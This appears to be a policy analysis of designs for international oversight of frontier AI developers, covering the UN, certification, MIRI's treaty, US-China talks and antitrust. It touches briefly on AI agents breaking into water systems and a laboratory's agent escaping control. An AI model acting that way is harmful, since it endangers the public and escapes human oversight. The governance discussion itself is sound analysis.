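One possible model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF assesses whether countries have adequate laws and enforce them, and publishes lists of those that fall short. It cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of dealing with listed countries, so governments often change their laws to get off the list. An AI coalition could publish similar assessments without waiting for a treaty or a court.

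In May, OpenAI supported a broader body, a global one led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The members would develop safety benchmarks and share information about risks. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes that Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible. These proposals describe what an organisation should achieve more than how it would be designed. A power to slow development is of little use until the members decide who can invoke it and on what evidence.

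American leadership would give the coalition real power over developers and chips from the start. A group of democracies could also exchange intelligence more freely than the whole UN could.

The United States, as leader, would be judging its own companies. The June order against Anthropic, which also cut off users in allied countries, shows why partners might worry. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body set international standards, and they recommend reserving seats for allies. A seat would give an ally a voice but would not stop Washington from acting alone. To prevent that, the members would have to let a panel from several countries review restrictions on access, including American ones.

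### An institution under the United Nations

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most prominent proposal for a UN institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
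2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The 22 original signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries missing at the launch.

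Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the signatories asked for fewer powers than that agency has. They did not propose that the institution rule on violations or refer them to anyone for punishment. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency and does not specify the capability thresholds. Creating an enforcement body would take further negotiation.

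The best reason to involve the UN is that AI agents can harm people in countries with no frontier developer. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that most African countries, and others in the Global South, use frontier models without producing them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud and cyberattacks. These countries would have no say in an American regulator. They could supply a UN body with investigators and judges who have no stake in the rivalry between American and Chinese companies.

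The body's powers would depend on how UN members create it. The General Assembly can set up a panel or an office by a vote that no country can veto, but it cannot oblige a country to admit inspectors. A treaty can impose that obligation, but only on the countries that ratify it. The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

The Assembly has already used its own power once, to establish a scientific panel on AI in 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States opposed the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The panel reviews existing research, so it could help an investigator interpret evidence but could not collect any from a developer.

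Singapore has proposed a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a framework convention, in which countries accept general duties first and settle the details later. He would start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. He thinks the ITU could write the technical standards, but that verification needs a separate institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Biometric Update, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed the idea by 23 November. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) also argue that AI executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

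At a November summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked members to begin talks on an AI risk management framework, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight. Framework conventions usually take longer than that to produce binding details, so this route is unlikely to produce an investigator with a right of access soon.

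American opposition is the most obvious obstacle. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union objected as well as the United States, although the Commission's president had signed the Call two months before. Governments that support an institution in principle may still oppose a particular text.

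The Assembly will next discuss the subject on 15 December, at an informal plenary meant to build political support before a global dialogue on AI governance in May 2027. Informal meetings do not adopt resolutions, so this one cannot create the institution.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, becoming the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog. China was still promoting it a year later, when Xi Jinping used a speech in Shanghai to offer developing countries Chinese AI technology and training. These offers may attract members, but they concern access to AI more than inspection of the companies that build it. A Chinese-led organisation would also face the same doubts about Chinese developers that an American-led one would face about American developers.

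### Certifying countries and restricting trade

An international body could inspect governments and leave companies to them. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would work in four steps:

1. It would set minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. It would audit the country's laws and how well the government enforces them, and certify the country if they were adequate.
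3. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to them.
4. Countries would therefore seek certification to protect their trade.

Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise air safety, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries that do not meet its standards.

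This design suits governments that refuse to let foreign inspectors into their companies. The auditors mainly check the national regulator, so they see fewer trade secrets. Ministers also have a reason to stop protecting a careless company, because losing certification would hurt other exporters.

President Emmanuel Macron recently told the Barbados summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. According to PYMNTS's summary of their commentary, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members could combine their markets and require pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Such a group could begin without the United States or China.

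The group would have to be large. Suppose a developer, Alder, would gain 20 by breaking a rule, and the only penalty is exclusion from the group's markets. If the detection rate is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, breaking the rule raises Alder's chance of exclusion by 0.45, so the markets must be worth at least 20/0.45, or about 44, to Alder. Eliminating false alarms would lower that only to 40. A group whose markets were worth 30 to Alder would therefore need to recruit more members or detect more violations.

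Trade bans would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, and members would be tempted to use the rules to protect their own industries. The design covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue in a certified country. A country with good laws can still fail to trace a particular agent, so certification is better suited to preventing incidents than to deciding who caused one.

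### A treaty to halt dangerous development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Existing AI applications would remain available. The draft has four main parts:

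1. **Limits on training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. Smaller but still substantial runs would need monitoring.
2. **Control of chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility. At $30,000 a chip, that covers clusters costing about half a million dollars.
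3. **Inspection.** A technical body would monitor the chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It could also inspect undeclared sites that came under suspicion, with the help of members' intelligence.
4. **Enforcement.** Members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits "protective actions" against any country that is trying to build superintelligence, including countries outside the treaty. These include sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware.

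The case for such severe measures rests on the view that building superintelligence would be a mistake nobody could correct. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that no technical solution is in sight for keeping people in control of AI systems vastly more capable than they are, and that testing before release cannot provide one. If that is right, fining a developer after it has built superintelligence would be useless, so the body has to stop the project first. A halt is also easier to check than good conduct, because a large cluster of undeclared chips would itself be a violation.

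The MIRI researchers accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, give up America's lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also accept that it could create opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of it.

Another problem is that the enforcement article would let a member use force on credible evidence without first obtaining a ruling. The threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would then have a legal basis and rest on better information, but each government would still judge the evidence for itself, so a false alarm could start a war. Requiring a quick ruling from an independent panel would reduce that danger, except when a member believed that even a few hours' delay would be too long.

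The treaty would also leave many ordinary incidents unresolved. An agent built on a model that complies with the treaty's limits on training could still break into a hospital's computer systems, and another body would have to find out whose agent it was.

### A single international laboratory

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member countries would jointly support it, share the benefits and ban all other such projects. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes.

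A monopoly on advanced AI development would simplify inspection, as the Baruch Plan's monopoly would have done for atomic energy. Any other advanced AI project would be illegal, so inspectors would not need to judge how carefully its staff tested their models. The monopoly's developers would also have no rivals, so they could delay a model without falling behind.

But it would also put the greatest power in one place. If the laboratory's own agent escaped, the laboratory would be the suspect, but it would also hold the logs and might be the only organisation able to understand them. The member countries would need a separate inspectorate with its own experts, and few experts would be available because nobody outside the laboratory could work on comparable models. Locke's question about who judges the ruler would be especially hard to answer.

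Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to work out how to enforce the ban or show that countries would agree to it. A country that expects to win the race has the least reason to join a shared laboratory. The proposal therefore describes an agreement the leading powers might eventually reach more than the first steps toward it.

### An intrusion that two developers deny

Suppose Alder is an American company and Birch a Chinese one. An AI agent enters the control system of a water company in Mombasa, Kenya, and shuts off the pumps for two days. The intruder behaved much like Alder's agents. Both companies deny responsibility, and Alder says that Birch imitated its agents.

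The first option is Hassabis's body, assuming it has become mandatory and has FINRA's power to demand records. Its examiners search Alder's logs and find no match. They cannot search Birch's unless Birch wants American customers, so the case stops with only one suspect examined. If Alder's logs are complete, suspicion shifts to Birch. But the Chinese government could easily reject the finding because it would come from an American organisation that Birch's competitors pay for.

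The UN institution would look more impartial. Kenya's president signed the Call, so his government would probably bring the case, and the institution could invite the American and Chinese governments to discuss it. It would then ask both companies under suspicion for their logs. Unless a treaty gave it a right to the logs, either government could refuse, and the case would stop before anyone had searched them. Kenya could go to the Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes there.

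Certification would do more to help identify the culprit. The International AI Organization's standards could require certified countries to make developers preserve their logs and search them after an incident, though the organization would not look for the culprit itself. If the American and Chinese regulators each ordered a search and reported finding nothing, the auditors could ask how the regulators carried out the searches, and a country that refused to explain would risk losing its certification.

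If both explanations look sound, the auditors can take the case no further. Somebody may have run the agent on a self-hosted model, or one of the regulators may have helped to hide the evidence. The auditors cannot tell which, because they have seen the procedures but not the logs. They could withdraw certification from a country they suspected of a cover-up, but members would then have to restrict trade with the United States or China because one city went without water for two days, and most would probably avoid doing so.

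All three designs fail because no investigator has the right to search both developers' logs. Certification standards could provide one by requiring each country to admit a joint team after a serious incident. The team would include investigators from countries without frontier developers and would examine the original records under secrecy rules. An arbitration panel could then decide the case or rule it unproven. A compensation fund could pay the water company in the meantime. The American and Chinese governments would still have to accept the requirement before the intrusion, without knowing which of them it would embarrass.

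### The designs compared

"Open" means that the proposal leaves the matter for later negotiation. Where a design has several versions, the table describes the one above.

| Design | Who is bound | Who investigates | Who rules | Who punishes | Who pays | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law with shared standards | Developers within each government's reach | National regulators and police | National regulators and courts | The same governments | Mainly taxpayers | The developer's home government, by withholding records |
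| Hassabis's standards body | Developers that want American customers, once testing is mandatory | The body's testers | The body, under government supervision | The body, by keeping a model off the American market | Developers | The US government; any developer while testing is voluntary |
| US-led coalition | Open, but probably developers in member countries | Open | Open | Member governments, if they follow FATF's example | Open | Probably the United States |
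| UN institution in the Call | Countries that join | The institution, if countries give it access | Open | Open | Open | Any country, by staying out |
| Certification of countries | Governments, and civilian developers through them | National regulators, which the organisation audits | The organisation, on certification only | Members, through trade bans | Open | Large economies that refuse to restrict trade |
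| MIRI's draft treaty | Members, though others also face protective actions | A technical body, helped by members' intelligence | Members may act without a prior ruling | Members, by force as a last resort | Presumably members | The United States or China, by staying out or leaving |
| MAGIC | All advanced AI developers in member countries | Open | Open | Members, by enforcing the ban | Members | Any leading AI country that stays out |

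## Who would join, and what would restrain the body

Every design for a common body depends on the United States and China, which host most of the frontier developers and have the most to lose by joining. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting inspections, but inspectors would find little to check there.

### Why the leaders gain by staying out

Suppose that each time one of the two countries joins, AI becomes safer for both and each gains 10. A member loses 4 to inspections and delays. A country that joins alone also falls behind its rival, so it loses another 15 and the rival gains 15.

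| | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **United States joins** | 16 each | United States −9, China 25 |
| **United States stays out** | United States 25, China −9 | 0 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains 9 by staying out, whatever the other does. Joining would therefore be worthwhile if only members received a benefit worth more than 9.

A treaty could also include a clause that it takes effect only once both countries have joined. Neither would then risk joining alone, and the choice would be between 16 and 0. But the clause would let either country block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect.

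The example also assumes that both governments see a serious danger. A government that values its lead at 50, or thinks inspections wouldn't make anyone safer, would need a much larger incentive to join.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump has mostly opposed any restraint on AI. On 24 September, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

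Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. This is a strategic reason for not slowing down. A slowdown that applied equally to both countries could preserve the lead, but only if Washington could check that China was slowing down too.

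China sounds more willing. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control. According to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But preventing misuse does not require slower AI development. China is behind in advanced chips, so a freeze would keep it in second place, much as the Baruch Plan would have kept the Soviet Union. If Trump described China's position correctly, neither government wanted a slowdown in September.

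### The dialogue and the incident channel

China's Commerce Ministry said that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the White House summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

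Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The channel would let either government alert the other directly to a serious incident. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

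EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list these topics. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what should happen after one. They had agreed to hold another exchange by November, but had not announced a date as of 17 November.

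Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

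Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his September position. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them. The reports of the summit do not mention progress on the channel's staffing or thresholds. The next opportunity for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two presidents plan to meet again.

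### What an alert does for a disputed incident

Suppose an agent shuts down a Texas city's water supply, and American investigators suspect Birch, the Chinese developer in the earlier example. Washington can use the channel to ask Beijing about it before accusing anyone. Beijing can tell Birch to stop its agents and keep its logs. If Beijing replies that it did not order the attack, Washington may be less likely to retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

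The alert does not establish whose agent it was. If China replies that Birch found nothing, the United States has no right to check Birch's logs. It also could not check a claim that the attack was an accident. Nobody would rule on the case or compensate the city. If the same attack happened in Mombasa, Kenya could not use the channel, because it belongs to the United States and China.

A government can also warn only about what it knows. OpenAI's staff missed the significance of their own alerts before the Hugging Face attack, so the US government would have been unlikely to have a warning to pass on. A low threshold for using the channel would bring many reports of minor incidents, while a high one would delay warnings until officials were certain.

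The two countries' armed forces have a more developed arrangement for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes regular meetings that review how each side has applied agreed rules of behaviour, whereas the AI channel has no published rules to review. Even an established line helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

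### Chips, markets and shared benefits

The United States could offer China better access to chips in return for joining. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own chips, so an offer of more H200s would probably not persuade Beijing to join. The newer Blackwell chips might be more attractive. Trump has suggested that the United States could allow their sale in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

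But the United States cannot take chips back if China later expels the inspectors, and the chips would speed up the development that the body is supposed to monitor. Renting out computing power would be safer, since a provider can cut off a customer's access. American policy is moving away from such rentals. A rule announced on 16 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

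Access to chips may be a stronger incentive for other countries. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. Those governments might admit a common investigator in return for an exemption.

Countries could also make access to their markets depend on membership, but China can retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, and China has previously banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A coalition that tried to exclude Chinese developers would need other suppliers of such minerals, or enough members to make retaliation expensive for China.

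Countries without frontier developers might join for shared benefits, such as early warnings about dangerous flaws, help with investigations, or access to advanced models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered help with peaceful nuclear energy. However, a country can download an open model without admitting an inspector, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is already courting other countries with open-source AI.

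Neither the United States nor China needs that kind of help. A common body could probably help each of them most by providing a reliable view of what the other's developers are doing. Neither can get that view without giving the same in return.

### How a small agreement might grow

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with about two dozen countries in 1987. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members switch to substitutes. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The precedent is encouraging, but the United States and the European Community, both major producers of the chemicals, were members from the start. Substitutes were also becoming available, while there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model.

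Britain is trying to start without an agreement between the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that an official quoted by Politico described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". But the G20 includes both countries, so the compact itself would need their approval.

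A smaller group could begin by investigating one case. In November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham says the attack used AI, and nobody has yet established who was responsible. Britain and its partners could let a joint team search the relevant records of companies within their jurisdictions. If that worked, they could agree on how long developers must keep logs, and later agree on a panel to decide disputed cases. Investigations would be useful even if the group never agreed on the panel.

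Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China first exchange limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. They might begin with a common form for incident reports, then exchange sealed hashes of logs. Both steps would make a later investigation easier without requiring either country to let in the other's inspectors.

### How the body could go wrong

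Countries also have good reasons to fear the body. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is called *capture*, and it can happen without bribery. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI body would also be tempted to rely on the companies' experts, and large developers could persuade it to adopt rules that only they can afford to follow.

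A leading state could use the body against its rivals. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. China and the United States would each have to consider whether an inspector in its data centres was also working for the other. Inspectors would also handle secrets from every leading developer, so one spy or careless employee could do more damage at the body than at any single company.

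The danger grows with the body's powers. If it could shut down data centres anywhere, whoever controlled it could decide which countries and companies were allowed to have advanced AI. Locke made the same objection to unchecked rulers. Even honest officials could stop the wrong developer by mistake.

### When competitors agree to slow down

An agreement between developers to delay releasing models can protect the public, but it can also protect the developers from competition. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if they are well intended. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in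 favour of competition.

Informal government approval does not solve the problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court held that this gave them no immunity. The companies that signed the September accord should therefore not assume that the President's support would protect an agreement to delay their models.

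The law allows less drastic cooperation, and a developer can pause on its own. The federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. That statement should cover many warnings about agents. But the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so companies have less guidance on how to avoid lawsuits like those over "pacing".

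Companies that want to slow down together have three main options:

1. **Ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.** The department would say whether it intended to challenge the plan. This is the simplest option, but the letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing.
2. **Use the Defense Production Act.** Federal officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and oversee their meetings, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.
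3. **Persuade Congress to set the limit or authorise a body to set it.** Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included measures to manage the pace of development among its principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK. A company that obeys a legal limit does not need an agreement with its competitors.

The third option is the strongest but also the slowest. It would cover only American law, so an international slowdown would need similar protection in Europe and elsewhere. Under any of the options, developers should give their release plans to the body's staff and not to each other.

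### Safeguards and their costs

The table matches each danger with a safeguard. Most of them make the body slower or weaker.

| Danger | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by developers | Rotate inspectors between companies, and bar them from working for those companies for two years afterwards | Inspectors know each company's systems less well, and fewer experts apply |
| Use by a leading state | Separate investigators from judges, and exclude judges from the countries in dispute | The judges need time to learn the case |
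| Leaks of secrets | Examine records on the developer's premises, and take away only the findings | Comparing several developers' records takes longer |
| Limits on competition | Publish the reasons for every restriction | Removing secrets takes time, and what remains may still help an attacker |
| Concentration of power | Limit the body to listed violations, and set expiry dates for its orders | It cannot act against a new danger until members extend the list |
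| Error with no appeal | Let a second panel review the ruling | Final penalties come later |

An appeal need not weaken deterrence much. In the earlier example with fairly good evidence, the detection rate was 0.5 and the false-alarm rate was 0.05. If an appeal panel overturned 10% of correct penalties and 60% of mistaken ones, these rates would fall to 0.45 and 0.02. The penalty needed to deter a violation worth 100 would rise only from 222 to 233, while an honest developer's average loss would fall from 11 to about 5.

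This calculation leaves out delays like the one over Flight MH17. If a developer can continue a prohibited training run during an appeal, it may finish the model before it loses. An order to stop should therefore remain in force during the appeal, which a panel should hear within days. A fine can wait until the appeal is decided, because a developer that has to deposit the money first gains little from the delay.

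Separating investigators from judges can delay action in an emergency. To reduce the delay, one judge could be on call to approve a short suspension within hours, and a different panel could hear the full case.

Expiry dates need the most care. They suit emergency orders but, given the vetoes over Syria, not the investigator's own mandate. If suspensions expired after 14 days, the investigator would need the developer's logs within that time. To prevent a developer from benefiting by delay, a judge could extend the suspension until it handed them over.
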